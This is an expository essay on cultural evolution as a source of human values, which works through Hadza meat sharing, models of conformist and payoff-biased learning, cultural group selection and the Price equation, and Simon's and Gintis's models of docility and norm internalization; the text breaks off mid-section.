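# Cultural Evolution as a Source of Human Values

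## Three sources of human motives: genes, individual learning and culture

Cultural evolution is change over time in the frequency of socially learned ideas, skills and norms. Norms are rules that members of a group expect each other to follow, such as how to divide a kill, whom to marry or how loudly to talk. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson, Joseph Henrich and others have modeled their theory of this process on genetic evolution. People copy some practices more readily than others, so the mix of practices changes over generations. The theory is best known as an account of technology and cooperation, but it also bears on values, the things a person wants for their own sake. If culture shapes values, human motives have a source besides genes and individual learning.

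Suppose a hunter's camp has a custom of giving neighbours four of every ten portions of meat from a kill. He follows it both in public and when nobody would know. If he returns after dark with ten portions from a kill no one has heard about, he still leaves four at other people's hearths without saying anything. He gets no thanks for them, and nobody would have reproached him for eating them.

This hunter is imaginary, but anthropologists have argued for half a century over similar behaviour in real people. The debate has often concerned the Hadza, a people of about 1,000 in northern Tanzania, many of whom still hunt and gather most of their food. Hadza hunters share meat well beyond the household, and it is not obvious why.

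### Explaining the four portions

Natural selection tends to raise fitness, a creature's expected success in leaving descendants, and a hunter who gives away food seems to lower his own. Kinship is one genetic explanation for such giving. A gene for helping can spread when r × b > c, a condition known as Hamilton's rule after the biologist William Hamilton, where c is the fitness the helper loses, b is the fitness the recipient gains and r is how closely the two are related. For a first cousin r is 1/8, so a portion of food must benefit the cousin more than eight times as much as it would have benefited the hunter. For an unrelated neighbour r is zero, so giving never meets the condition.

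Reciprocity could explain sharing with unrelated neighbours, since a hunter who gives meat away on a lucky day may receive some on an unlucky one. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, accept that this works for pairs who meet repeatedly, but they doubt, based on formal models, that it can explain complex human societies. Reciprocity also fits one set of Hadza field data badly. According to *Hadza meat sharing*, a successful hunter does not control who gets his kill, and his reward may be status as a desirable neighbour. Stibbard-Hawkes, Smith and Apicella (2022), in *Why Hunt?*, review two other explanations for sharing. On the "tolerated theft" account, a hunter who has eaten his fill has less reason to defend the remaining meat than hungry neighbours have to take it. On the signalling account, he shares to advertise his skill or generosity.

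Apart from kinship, all of these explanations depend on other people seeing the meat or knowing who gave it, so they don't explain a gift made unseen in the dark. A genetic account of that gift requires a further assumption. Perhaps selection produced a general fondness for neighbours, or a dread of being thought stingy, that operates whether or not anyone is looking. Such a motive might reduce fitness only slightly in a small camp, where secrets seldom last.

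The hunter's own learning could explain his sharing differently. As a boy he kept a whole carcass, and the neighbours grumbled for days. The next time he shared, and they praised him. The grumbling and praise were sanctions, which are penalties or rewards that other people give for breaking or keeping a norm. From them he learned that giving away four portions earns goodwill. On this explanation too, he shares as a means to something else, unless the experience changed what he wants as well as what he expects.

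Neither story does much to explain why he gives four. Culture does, because he grew up where four was the custom, and if the custom had been two he would presumably give two. Science News' *The way hunter-gatherers share food shows how cooperation evolved* reported a similar pattern among the Hadza, who move between camps. When researchers let them put honey-filled straws into a common pot, their contributions followed the norms of their current camp rather than any settled personal generosity. Some evolutionary psychologists would reply that a single evolved psychology can produce different norms in different conditions, so that a camp with scarce game shares more. That may explain some of the variation. But Richerson and colleagues point out that populations with the same environment and technology often have quite different institutions, which is hard to explain by conditions alone.

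The hunter may follow a custom only because of sanctions. He may also have internalized it, meaning that he has come to value keeping the norm and does so without sanctions. Internalization would explain why he leaves portions even in the dark.

Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues asked 110 Hadza adults why they give food to people outside their household. The largest group of answers, about a quarter, concerned the giver's own character ("I have a good heart"). When given a list of seven motives, 73% put reciprocity among their top three, and only 30% included the wish to avoid complaints. Such self-reports are weak evidence, and nearly everyone also said yes to every motive when the interviewers asked about each in turn.

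Hadza adults appeared less generous in an experiment where they made their choices privately. In *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025) had 117 Hadza adults divide food between themselves and another member of the camp, either by giving some away or by taking some of the other person's. Among those who started with more, 40.9% gave and 30% took even more. Among those who started with less, 59% took, often beyond the point of equality, according to Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers*. The most common choice overall was to take everything. The researchers conclude that Hadza sharing could result from demands by those who have less, or from norms of fairness that other people uphold, without any private preference for equality.

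The food at stake was banana chips from a visiting researcher, and a custom about sharing meat may not extend to them. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who share in public would also share unseen. The hunter is probably in a minority, and even the 40.9% who gave may have done so out of ordinary kindness rather than because they had internalized a custom.

### What selection favours and what people want

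Genes can contribute to the hunter's motives without contributing a wish for fitness. Although natural selection favours fitness, people want food, company and esteem, and many use contraception. A taste for sugar once led people to ripe fruit and now leads them to ice cream, without any thought of descendants. Richerson and colleagues write that "no organism experiences natural selection". Animals live or die, and breed or fail to breed, for particular local reasons, and biologists use "natural selection" to describe the resulting change in gene frequencies.

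One might expect selection to do best by building creatures that care about fitness and nothing else. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, show why it need not. They work with reward functions, rules that give each outcome a number for how desirable it is to an agent, and they define the optimal reward function as the one that gives the agent the highest expected fitness across the environments it might face:

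r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

Here h is the agent's whole life history when it learns by reward function r, and F(h) is the fitness that history yields. The agent observes r but never F, which appears only in the outer calculation.

In one of their simulations, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each time step without hunger adds one unit of fitness. Water adds none, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Many produced more fitness than the best one that tracked hunger alone, and all of these penalized thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal. The best value was 0.04, on a scale where rewards ran from −1 to 1, and agents that found relief from thirst too rewarding drank a lot and ate too little. So an agent that dislikes thirst for its own sake can leave more descendants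 than one rewarded only for what adds directly to fitness, because learning within one life is slow and the right desire speeds it up.

A computer that tests every candidate reward function and keeps the best one is still a designer with an aim, or at least serves people who have one. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation in which no central procedure picks the parents. Each agent inherits its parent's reward function with random mutations, learns during its life to collect as much of that reward as it can, and eventually dies of hunger or old age, with or without offspring. Selection "designs" in the sense that some inherited variants leave more copies because of what they do for their carriers. The surviving variants look as though somebody chose them for a purpose, but selection is only the result of births and deaths and has no purpose.

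Individual learning is a second source of motives. It keeps the habits that brought reward, and it works faster than genetic evolution but only within one life. Culture could be a third source. Practices vary, people acquire them from one another, and some spread further than others. Richerson and colleagues hold that the logic is very similar to that of genetic change, even though many of the processes differ. Practices survive when people notice, copy, teach and enforce them, and when they help the groups that practise them to outlast other groups or attract their members (cultural group selection). A practice can survive without raising its carrier's fitness, as vows of celibacy have for many centuries through teaching alone.

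The parallel between genetic and cultural evolution is limited because people, unlike genes, partly choose what they copy, and they choose with goals already in mind. To the extent that they keep only the customs that serve those goals, culture gives them tools and does not shape their motives.

The three sources also work through one another. Genes built the brain that learns, and much of what it learns comes from other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) separates proximate explanations of how a trait works from ultimate explanations of how creatures came to have it. A hunter may follow a local norm both because he feels he ought to and because selection favoured people who pick up local norms.

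### Ends and means

Saying that culture supplies tools, or that it designs motives, assumes a distinction between means and ends. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) draws this distinction with two functions. The transition function represents knowledge of means, which consists of a person's beliefs about what leads to what. For example, the person may believe that opening the fridge in the kitchen produces chocolate with probability 0.9. The reward function represents ends, or how much the person wants each outcome, such as 10 for chocolate and 0 for the kitchen itself. Opening the fridge is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, only because it can lead to chocolate.

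To illustrate the distinction with invented numbers, suppose the hunter values each portion he keeps at 1 and the neighbours' anger at −20. A second hunter has the same wants, but also places a value of 5 on having given the customary share for its own sake.

| | Gives four | Keeps ten, even chance that neighbours find out | Keeps ten, nobody would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter who only fears sanctions | 6 | 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0 | 10 |
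| Hunter who has internalized the norm | 6 + 5 = 11 | 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0 | 10 |

Both men give in daylight, but after dark the first keeps everything while the second still gives. The second man values giving for its own sake, though other things can matter more to him. If his children are hungry and each portion is worth 2, giving is worth 12 + 5 = 17 and keeping is worth 20, so he keeps the meat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a diner who feels motivated to follow the tipping norm but doesn't tip.

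It may be impossible to score some goals this way. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue that many biological drives act as limits to stay within, such as gathering food while keeping the risk of death below some level, and that no single reward number can represent such a goal. A hunter might treat the four portions as a limit of this kind rather than as something worth 5. Ends would still be distinct from means, but the calculation would have to change.

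Learning can turn an outcome into an end in itself. In an experiment that Rigoli and Lennon describe, rats saw a visual cue before receiving sugar water. The experimenters then put the rats off the sugar water by pairing it with a chemical that made them sick. The rats still repeatedly pressed a lever that produced the cue but no food. They could hardly have wanted the cue as a means of getting sugar water, so it had apparently become an end.

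Other people can have a similar effect. Receiving plastic discs did not make children aged three to five work better until they had watched their peers receive discs. Rigoli and Lennon interpret this as children adopting an end from others. But the result does not clearly rule out that the children concluded the discs must be good for something, which would be a belief about means.

The same ambiguity arises for a value learner, a machine that infers what people value, from their behaviour or other evidence, in order to act on it. Engineers normally write an artificial agent's reward function themselves, as Hamidi and Deacon note, and the agent then searches for behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts with observed behaviour and an assumption about how well the person pursues reward, then looks for a reward function that would make sense of the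 behaviour. More than one reward function usually fits. A machine that watched the two hunters in the table only in daylight could not tell them apart, even though the first would be glad of help in hiding meat and the second would have little use for it.

The hunter's case therefore raises two questions. Does culture give people new ends, or does it only teach them means to ends that genes and experience have already supplied? And if it does give them new ends, are those ends their own? More facts about the hunter's upbringing could settle the first question but may not settle the second, since two people could agree on how he came to care about the four portions and still disagree about whether the caring is his.

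## How norms spread within groups and by competition between groups

At one time few people in the hunter's camp gave away four portions of a kill, and later nearly everyone did. Cultural evolutionists explain such a change by what happens within groups and by competition between them. Within a camp, people copy some neighbours more than others, and they reward and punish one another. Across many camps, some groups outlast their rivals or attract more newcomers and imitators, so their norms spread. Boyd and Richerson modelled both processes in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), and later modellers have mostly built on that book.

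### Whom people copy

A young hunter could learn how to share meat by trial and error, but mistakes are harmful and some lessons take years to learn. Richerson and Henrich (2012) argue in *Tribal Social Instincts and the Cultural Evolution of Institutions to Solve Collective Action Problems* that when it is hard to find out the advantages and disadvantages of a behavior, people who follow simple rules for copying others can do better than people who rely on their own judgement alone.

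One such rule is to copy whoever does better, which modellers call payoff-biased learning. Suppose 70% of a camp give four portions and 30% keep everything, and keepers end up with more meat because nobody punishes them. Each year, everyone compares how much meat they have with one other person, picked at random, and a giver who meets a keeper switches with probability 0.2. In the first year, the proportion of givers falls by 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.042, to 65.8%. Payoff-biased learning therefore spreads stinginess as well as good arrows when stingy people do better.

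Success is often hard to see, so people also learn from those whom others respect, which is called prestige-biased learning. Richerson and Henrich cite a range of experiments in which children and adults were more likely to learn from skilful or prestigious people, and note that this influence extends to unrelated matters, as when a basketball star's admirers copy his politics. A prestigious person can exploit this by professing a belief that benefits her and harms her followers. Prestige can also favour cooperation, and *The Big Man Mechanism* (Henrich, Chudek and Boyd, 2015) models how this might happen when people defer to respected leaders.

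Conformist learning means copying the majority more often than its size alone would lead one to. A learner who copies one person at random is not a conformist in this sense. If 70% of the camp give four portions, she has a 70% chance of picking a giver, and the proportion stays where it was. In Boyd and Richerson's model each learner observes three people. If two of the three follow a custom, she adopts it with probability 2/3 + D/3, where D measures the strength of conformity. At D = 0 she copies at random, and at D = 1 she always goes with the majority. Adding up all the possible trios gives the proportion p' who follow the custom in the next generation, when p follow it now:

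p' = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

With p = 0.7 and D = 0.5, the change is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.042, so the custom rises to 74.2%. It would reach about 79% a generation later. A custom that started at 30% would fall by the same amount in the first step, to 25.8%.

The gain of 0.042 exactly offsets the loss from payoff-biased learning in the earlier example. If both worked at those strengths over the same period, 70% would be a tipping point, above which the costly custom would spread and below which it would collapse. Conformity can therefore protect a costly custom that is already common, but it makes it harder for a new one to spread.

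How strongly real people conform is less clear than how conformity works in mathematical models. *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* (Richerson, Baldini and colleagues, 2016), a review of the evidence, reports that experimental subjects, most of them students, tend to copy success when they can see it and otherwise follow the majority.

### Customs that cost their followers

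Genes pass from parents to children, so a gene that causes its carriers to have fewer children will normally become rarer. Children learn customs from their parents, but also from teachers, priests and chiefs. Boyd and Richerson showed that a custom learned from people other than parents can spread even if it lowers its followers' fitness.

Some invented numbers make the point. Half the adults in a population follow a custom of long religious study. They have eight children for every ten that other adults have, but they are twice as likely to become teachers. Followers therefore make up 8/18 of parents, weighted by their children, and 2/3 of teachers. If a child takes after a parent six times in ten and a teacher four times in ten, the proportion in the next generation is

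0.6 × 0.444 + 0.4 × 0.667 = 0.533

The custom rose from 50% to about 53%, even though its followers had fewer children. It would have become less common if children had learned from teachers less than a quarter of the time.

Sociobiologists argued that behaviour should tend to raise fitness however people acquire it, because natural selection would have altered or destroyed the capacity for culture if culturally acquired behaviour tended to lower fitness. *Does biology constrain culture* (Rogers 1988) calls this the "argument from natural origins". The argument is reasonable for the average custom, but it doesn't rule out particular customs that lower fitness. A child who learns from teachers may pick up medicine and metalwork along with celibacy, and selection acts on their combined effect. Selection may even have favoured people who adopt their group's norms as their own goals.

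Sanctions can also sustain wasteful customs. Fear of his neighbours' anger was enough to make the hunter give away four portions in daylight. If the custom were to burn four portions instead, he would still keep six if he obeyed and face the same anger if he didn't. He would therefore burn the meat, even though nobody would get to eat it. Boyd and Richerson put this result in the title of their 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*.

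In the model, someone has to punish offenders, which takes time and can lose the punisher friends. A person who follows the norm but lets others enforce it seems to do better than an enforcer. But when nearly everyone complies, enforcers rarely have to act. If an enforcer loses 1 unit of payoff by scolding an offender, and there is one offence in a hundred meetings, the average loss is only 0.01 per meeting. A slight tendency to conform may then be enough to keep enforcement common. People can also punish those who fail to punish, or refuse to help anyone with a bad reputation, at little loss to themselves. The Turkana, cattle herders in northern Kenya, use several of these methods. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) reports that men who show cowardice on a cattle raid face beatings and fines from their age mates,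 who may also be slower to help them later.

Sanctions don't always support cooperation. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had people in 16 societies play a game in which each player could contribute to a common pot and then pay to punish others. In some places players punished the most generous contributors as well as the stingiest, and cooperation there stayed low. Richerson and Henrich accept that the same mechanisms can uphold practices that hurt both the individual and the group. They count this in the theory's favour because anthropologists have described such practices. But the theory must then also explain why a camp settles on one norm rather than another, since sanctions could stabilize sharing meat, burning it or avoiding it on certain days.

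### Why neighbouring groups stay different

Groups must differ in their norms for competition between them to affect which norms survive. Researchers measure this difference with F_ST, the fraction of a trait's total variance that is between groups. Suppose 80% of people in one camp give four portions, and 20% do in another camp of the same size. Each camp is 0.3 away from the overall average of 0.5, so the variance between camps is 0.3² = 0.09. The total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so F_ST is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. F_ST would be 0 if the same share of people gave four portions in both camps, and 1 if everyone did in one camp and nobody did in the other.

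Migration reduces genetic differences between groups because migrants pass on their genes. Differences in custom can survive migration if people tend to copy the majority. Suppose everyone gives in one camp and nobody gives in the next, and one person in twenty moves in each direction every generation. If migrants kept their customs and children copied adults at random, 56% of one camp and 44% of the other would give after 20 generations, and F_ST, the share of variation that lies between groups, would be about 0.015. With conformist learning of strength D = 0.5, the camps would instead settle at about 91% and 9%, and F_ST would stay near 0.69. If one person in ten moved each generation, conformity of that strength would not prevent the camps from eventually becoming alike.

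Sanctions have the same effect. If a man marries into a four-portion camp and keeps his whole kill, his new neighbours will soon show their disapproval, whatever the custom where he grew up. Children see the local custom around them. In one experiment, preschoolers also preferred to learn from people with their own accent, which would make foreigners' customs harder to pass on.

Razib Khan, in *Unitary mindfulness in collective action*, gives the example of a woman who marries into another people. Her children get half their genes from her, but they may speak only their father's language and hold only his people's values. Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality*, extend this to whole groups. If winning groups routinely absorb the losers and resocialize them, this mixing keeps neighbouring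 groups genetically similar while the winners' culture replaces the losers'. Selection between groups can then be strong for culture even where it is weakest for genes.

### How one group's norms replace another's

The most Darwinian way for norms to spread is for groups that hold them to grow, split and take territory while other groups break up. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) tried to estimate the speed of this process from early ethnographies of New Guinea, where small groups fought often. Five of the ethnographies had enough detail to calculate the share of groups that disappeared per 25-year generation, which ranged from about 8% to about 31%. Among the Mae Enga, five of 14 groups broke up over 50 years. The process need not involve much killing. Typically a group weakened through repeated fighting, suffered a bad defeat and scattered, and its members took refuge with relatives and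 friends elsewhere.

Soltis and colleagues calculated that, at those rates, a beneficial norm would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread from one group to most of the others in a region. That could fit the slow growth of societies over the last 10,000 years, but it is much too slow to explain customs that change within a lifetime. The estimate also assumes that norms determined which groups survived. The ethnographers could count the groups that scattered, but they couldn't tell from those counts whether the cause was a worse norm, a bad harvest or fewer fighting men.

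Norms can spread faster by copying, since no group has to break up first. People notice that a neighbouring group is richer or safer and adopt some of its practices, though one person may find this difficult to do alone. Handley and Mathew imagine one population whose norm forbids stealing livestock from anyone who keeps the same norm, and another whose norm forbids stealing only from relatives. The first population will prosper more. But a single herder in the second cannot get this benefit by switching alone, because his neighbours will go on stealing from him and may resent him for departing from their custom. Most of the herders would have to switch together. Outsiders also seldom see how all the parts of another society's arrangements fit together, so they may copy the wrong part.

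Norms can also spread when people move between groups. A family that leaves a quarrelsome camp for a peaceful one adds to the peaceful camp's numbers and, if it adopts the local norms, to the number of people who follow them. For this to work, the camp has to convert newcomers faster than they dilute its customs. All three routes depend on differences between groups, but they also reduce those differences, because groups become more alike as better-off ones gain members and imitators. Conformity, sanctions and local accidents have to renew the differences for norms to keep spreading in these ways.

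Richerson, Baldini and colleagues write that human choices drive copying and migration, and that some of these choices come from sympathy and loyalty. Both therefore overlap with what the anthropologist Manvir Singh calls subjective selection, in which people keep the customs they think serve their goals. When defeat forces a group to scatter, the outcome depends much less on what anyone likes about the winners' norms.

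The routes also lead to different predictions about behaviour. *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* distinguishes slow growth and imitation from direct conflict, and argues that only direct conflict should make people behave differently when a rival group is present. Some evidence of this kind comes from business. Handley and Mathew cite a study in which more competition between firms led to more cooperation within them. They regard it as the most direct support for cultural group selection before their own work. But firms have managers and written rules, which herders and foragers mostly lacked.

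### Weighing competition within groups against competition between them

A norm of giving can lose ground inside every group and still gain ground overall. The American geneticist George Price found an equation that keeps track of both effects. For a trait that people pass on unchanged, it can take this form:

w̄ Δp = β_B V_B + β_W V_W

Here Δp is the change in the proportion of people with the trait, and w̄ is average success at leaving copies, whether children or imitators. V_B and V_W are the trait's variances between and within groups. β_B is how much a group's average success rises with its proportion of givers, and β_W is how much giving changes a person's success relative to that of fellow group members.

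*Why cultural distance can promote or impede group-beneficial outcomes* (Beheim and Bell, 2024) discusses the standard case, in which each giver gives up a fixed amount c and produces a fixed benefit b for the group. A giver's success is then w₀ − c + bp, where w₀ is a baseline and p is the proportion of givers in the group. Someone who keeps everything gets w₀ + bp. So β_W is −c, and β_B is b − c.

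Of the two camps described earlier, one has 80 givers out of 100 and the other has 20 out of 100. In this example, w₀ = 10, c = 1 and b = 4.

| | Success of a giver | Success of a keeper | Givers before | Givers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp with many givers | 12.2 | 13.2 | 80% | 78.7% |
| Camp with few givers | 9.8 | 10.8 | 20% | 18.5% |
| Both camps together | | | 50% | 51.0% |

Keepers do better than givers in both camps, so giving declines in each. It still rises in the population as a whole because the camp with many givers grows faster. In the equation, the between-group part is 3 × 0.09 = 0.27, and the within-group part is −1 × 0.16 = −0.16. Dividing their sum by average success, 11.5, gives an increase of about 0.0096 in the share of givers.

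Giving spreads whenever the first part outweighs the second, that is, when (b − c)V_B > cV_W. In terms of F_ST this becomes

(b − c)/c > (1 − F_ST)/F_ST

which simplifies to F_ST × b > c. This is Hamilton's rule with F_ST in the place of relatedness. In the two camps 0.36 × 4 = 1.44, which is more than 1, so giving spreads. But if one person in ten now changes camp and keeps the old habit, F_ST drops to about 0.23. Then 0.23 × 4 is only 0.92, and the next round favours keeping.

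Most biologists doubt genetic group selection because, as Richerson and colleagues explain, genetic differences between groups larger than families don't last unless migration is very low or something powerful keeps recreating them. Henrich (2004) bases his account of why people cooperate with strangers partly on the contrast between genetic and cultural group selection.

Bell, Richerson and McElreath quantified the contrast. They measured cultural differences between neighbouring countries using answers to the World Values Survey, a set of opinion polls, and compared these with published genetic data. Khan uses their median values to calculate the right-hand side of the condition, which is 14.15 for culture and 311.5 for genes. These correspond to F_ST values of about 0.066 and 0.0032. A norm that leaves each follower one unit worse off would have to bring the group a net gain of more than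 14 units to spread by cultural selection, while a gene with the same effect on its carriers would need a net gain of more than 311.

These figures come from modern nations, and Bell and colleagues acknowledge that small groups in the last ice age may have differed more genetically. The economist Samuel Bowles has used a genetic F_ST of 0.076, which would lower the threshold to about 12, below the cultural one. Bell and colleagues consider 0.076 too high for neighbouring groups, and Handley and Mathew cite a recent analysis of 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in which the largest value was 0.002. Present evidence suggests that competition between groups acts more readily on culture than on genes, but nobody has measured the cultural F_ST of ice-age bands either.

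Few customs are productive enough to meet a ratio of 14 to one. But the calculation applies only to norms that leave their followers worse off than people who break them, and sanctions often change that. In the hunter's camp, people who keep everything risk their neighbours' anger and end up worse off than those who share, so sharing is stable. In a camp whose norm is to burn meat, burning is stable for the same reason. When the two camps compete, the one that eats its meat needs only a small advantage for its norm to spread. Much of the theory of cultural group selection concerns competition between norms that are each stable within their own group, where the ratio of 14 doesn't apply.

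### A test among Kenyan herders

Richerson, Baldini and colleagues list the conditions that cultural group selection requires, such as faithful transmission, large differences between groups, and norms that affect which groups succeed, and they find evidence for all of them. They concede that they cannot say precisely how much the process matters compared with other proposed explanations. Evidence that the conditions hold does not show that cultural group selection actually spread the norms. Handley and Mathew looked for a prediction that could help test whether it did.

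Researchers predicted that if competition between cultural groups shaped norms of cooperation, people would think it more important to help strangers who share their culture than strangers who don't. They recruited 793 people from nine clans of four herding peoples in northern Kenya, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, who compete for pasture, water and livestock. To measure cultural differences, they asked 759 of the participants whether they agreed with 49 statements about topics such as raiding, punishment and family life. They also presented 16 short scenarios in which a person could help or harm a stranger, for instance by sharing a well or stealing animals, and asked whether the person had acted rightly. Some participants heard that the stranger came from the same clan, and others that he came from another clan of the same people or from another people.

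Cultural F_ST ranged from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans and territorial sections of the same people, and from 0.087 to 0.215 between the four peoples. By the rule F_ST × b > c, altruism would need a benefit of about 5 to 11 times its cost to spread through competition between peoples, and at least 17 times its cost to spread through competition between clans.

Approval of cooperation fell as cultural difference (F_ST) rose. An increase in F_ST from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted probability that a participant would endorse the cooperative act. Geographic distance had no significant effect once the model included F_ST. When Handley and Mathew calculated F_ST separately for each type of norm, differences in raiding norms predicted cooperation best, and raiding is where one would expect competition between groups to matter most.

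The statistics are less decisive than they look. Distance and F_ST had a correlation of 0.93, so it is hard to separate their effects with these data. Handley and Mathew reply that differences over raiding were less closely correlated with distance, at 0.63. They also assigned the same F_ST, an average over all six pairs of peoples, to every participant asked about a stranger from another people, except some Rendille whom they asked specifically about the Samburu. The analysis therefore rests largely on the contrast between fellow members of a people and outsiders, and can't show whether a Turkana herder would rather help a culturally close foreigner than a culturally distant one.

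The Rendille come closest to testing this prediction, and they are an exception to it. They approved of cooperating with the Samburu more often than with another Rendille clan, even though that clan was culturally closer to them. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and they need the Samburu as friends. Handley and Mathew suggest that deliberation among elders may have produced this norm.

Hostility could produce cultural differences as well as result from them, because people who raid each other have fewer chances to learn from each other and some reason to look different. The participants also judged stories, and they might act differently if they had to share a real well in a drought.

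Handley and Mathew's best argument rests on the content of Turkana norms. In one Turkana area, raiding accounts for half of all deaths among adult men. Herders know the danger, and elders regularly try to negotiate peace. If people built the norms that served them, one would expect a norm against raiding neighbours. Turkana norms forbid raiding other Turkana, who number nearly a million and are mostly strangers to one another, but encourage raids on everyone else. Competition between cultural groups would explain why the ban stops at the ethnic boundary. The difficulty of enforcing a treaty across that boundary might also explain it, since a Turkana raider answers to his age mates and not to the Samburu. But that difficulty doesn't explain how the Turkana came to enforce peace among themselves on so large a scale.

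### The dispute over "group selection"

Some critics accept that groups compete but deny that this competition should be called natural selection. In *The False Allure of Group Selection*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2012) argues that natural selection explains design because it acts on things that copy themselves. The copying errors are random with respect to what would be useful, and success means having many copies after many generations. Human groups rarely fit that description. An empire that conquers its neighbours grows, but it doesn't produce many copies of itself. Its institutions also didn't arise at random, because people created them while trying to solve problems. Pinker concludes that calling its success selection adds nothing to an ordinary historical account.

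Henrich replied that group selection is one way to track evolutionary change. Biologists can often describe the same process by tallying the fitness of individuals, by counting effects on relatives, or by separating changes within groups from changes between them. The rule F_ST × b > c, for example, has the same form as Hamilton's rule. Which method to use depends on the problem. Henrich thinks that people who consider only one group at a time make mistakes. He gives the example of an animal that can eat only half of the food it finds, and can either give the rest to a random companion or leave it to rot. Within a single group, selection favours letting it rot, because feeding a companion helps a competitor. With several groups, selection will often favour some sharing, and everyone does better.

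Henrich replies that models of cultural evolution don't require exact copying. Of the 38 models in Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book, 19 deal with continuously varying traits and allow any amount of error in transmission. Some early models also included people who improve a practice on purpose, which rebuts the charge that such change falls outside the theory. This still leaves open how much of the improvement comes from selection and how much from people's deliberate efforts.

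Pinker also offers a rival explanation for cooperation with strangers, which is that human minds evolved in small groups where almost everyone would meet again, and modern people mistakenly apply the same instincts to strangers. Henrich objects that the evidence is against this. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. If generosity and the punishing of low offers were misapplied habits of village life, people in small face-to-face societies should show them at least as strongly as anyone. But in experiments across many societies, people from larger populations with more markets made fairer offers and were readier to punish unfair ones, and in some of the smallest societies nobody was willing to punish. These results count against the simple version of the mistake theory, but they don't by themselves support group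 selection, because norms of fair dealing could have spread with trade for other reasons.

Henrich argues that reputation, like punishment, can sustain almost any behavior. Americans think badly of a diner who leaves no tip, while in Japan a tip would seem odd. So even if people cooperate for the sake of their reputations, we still need to explain why cooperating earns a good reputation in their group.

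Other critics have returned to Price's equation, which in its full form has a further term for traits that change as they pass from one person to another. This term is usually small for genes but may be large for culture, because people alter what they learn. Nettle (2020) uses the equation to question how far culture undergoes selection as genes do. Lewens (2024), in *Cultural Selection*, adds that cultural reproduction causes trouble for highly formal accounts. For example, if a boy combines ways of sharing meat that he learned from two uncles, a rival camp and a story, it is hard to say whose practice he has copied. Lewens also stresses the role of human agency.

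How norms begin matters more for understanding values than what the process is called. When Rendille elders decide that their people should befriend the Samburu, the norm changes because of what the elders want, and selection acts only later, if the friendship helps the Rendille survive. People's existing goals would explain much of the content of their norms if most norms began this way, but much less if most began as local accidents and spread because the groups that held them prospered.

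## Why natural selection would let culture set people's goals

Most mammals digest milk well only until weaning. Their bodies then make much less lactase, the enzyme that breaks down milk sugar, and the same happens in about two thirds of humans. Most of the exceptions descend from people who kept cattle, goats or camels. In a herding family, an adult who could drink milk without cramps had an extra source of food, and mutations that keep lactase production going spread separately in Europe, East Africa and Arabia. Dairying favored these mutations, and as more adults could drink milk, keeping dairy animals became more worthwhile. Biologists call this gene–culture coevolution, in which genes and culture each change the selection pressures on the other. The genetic change was slow. Traces of milk fat in old pots show that Europeans used milk for thousands of years before the mutation became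 common there.

It is harder to see why natural selection would favour internalization, which needs a change in what people can come to want, than lactase persistence, which changed what they could digest. The hunter who leaves four portions in the dark has a brain that let his camp's custom become one of his own goals. The same openness would let a priest make people want celibacy, or a chief make them want to die in battle. A man who learned all the customs but kept his own goals could share when people were watching and eat all ten portions when they weren't, so we would expect him to leave more descendants.

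### Simon's tax on docility

Herbert Simon's *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism* (1990) proposed that people who benefit from social learning also accept some lessons that harm them. Simon called the tendency to accept social influence "docility." Docile people learn skills, as well as manners and attitudes that win support from others. They can't check every lesson for its effect on their fitness, and they would lose most of the benefit if they tried. Most people, for example, avoid hot stoves without ever having touched one. Teachers can therefore include some lessons that help other people but harm the learner, which Simon compared to a tax.

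In his model, docile people have on average X + d − c + bp children, and everyone else has X + bp. X is the number everyone would have without docility or altruism, d is the gain from docility, and c is the loss from the altruism docile people are taught. Each docile person's altruism adds b children to the population, and p is the proportion of docile people. Since both types benefit equally from bp, docile people have more children whenever d > c. Suppose X = 2, d = 0.5, c = 0.2, b = 0.6 and p = 0.5. Docile people then have 2.6 children and the others have 2.3. If teachers demanded sacrifices that raised c to 0.7, docile people would have only 2.1, and docility would decline.

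A docile person would do better still by accepting the useful lessons and rejecting the rest. Simon replied that people are poor at telling the two apart, and that guilt and shame make them follow even some lessons they recognize as bad for them. But much of his argument would work if teaching changed only beliefs. His example is the hundreds of millions of people who think that good behaviour improves their chances of a happy afterlife. They may behave well as a means to something they already want. Simon's tax therefore better explains why people would accept advice that is bad for them than why their goals would be open to change.

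### A gene for internalizing norms

The economist Herbert Gintis (2003), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*, applied the argument explicitly to people's goals. He modeled a gene variant, or allele, that lets its carriers internalize norms. The first norm in his model benefits the person who follows it, and his examples of such norms include good hygiene, steady work habits and planning for the future.

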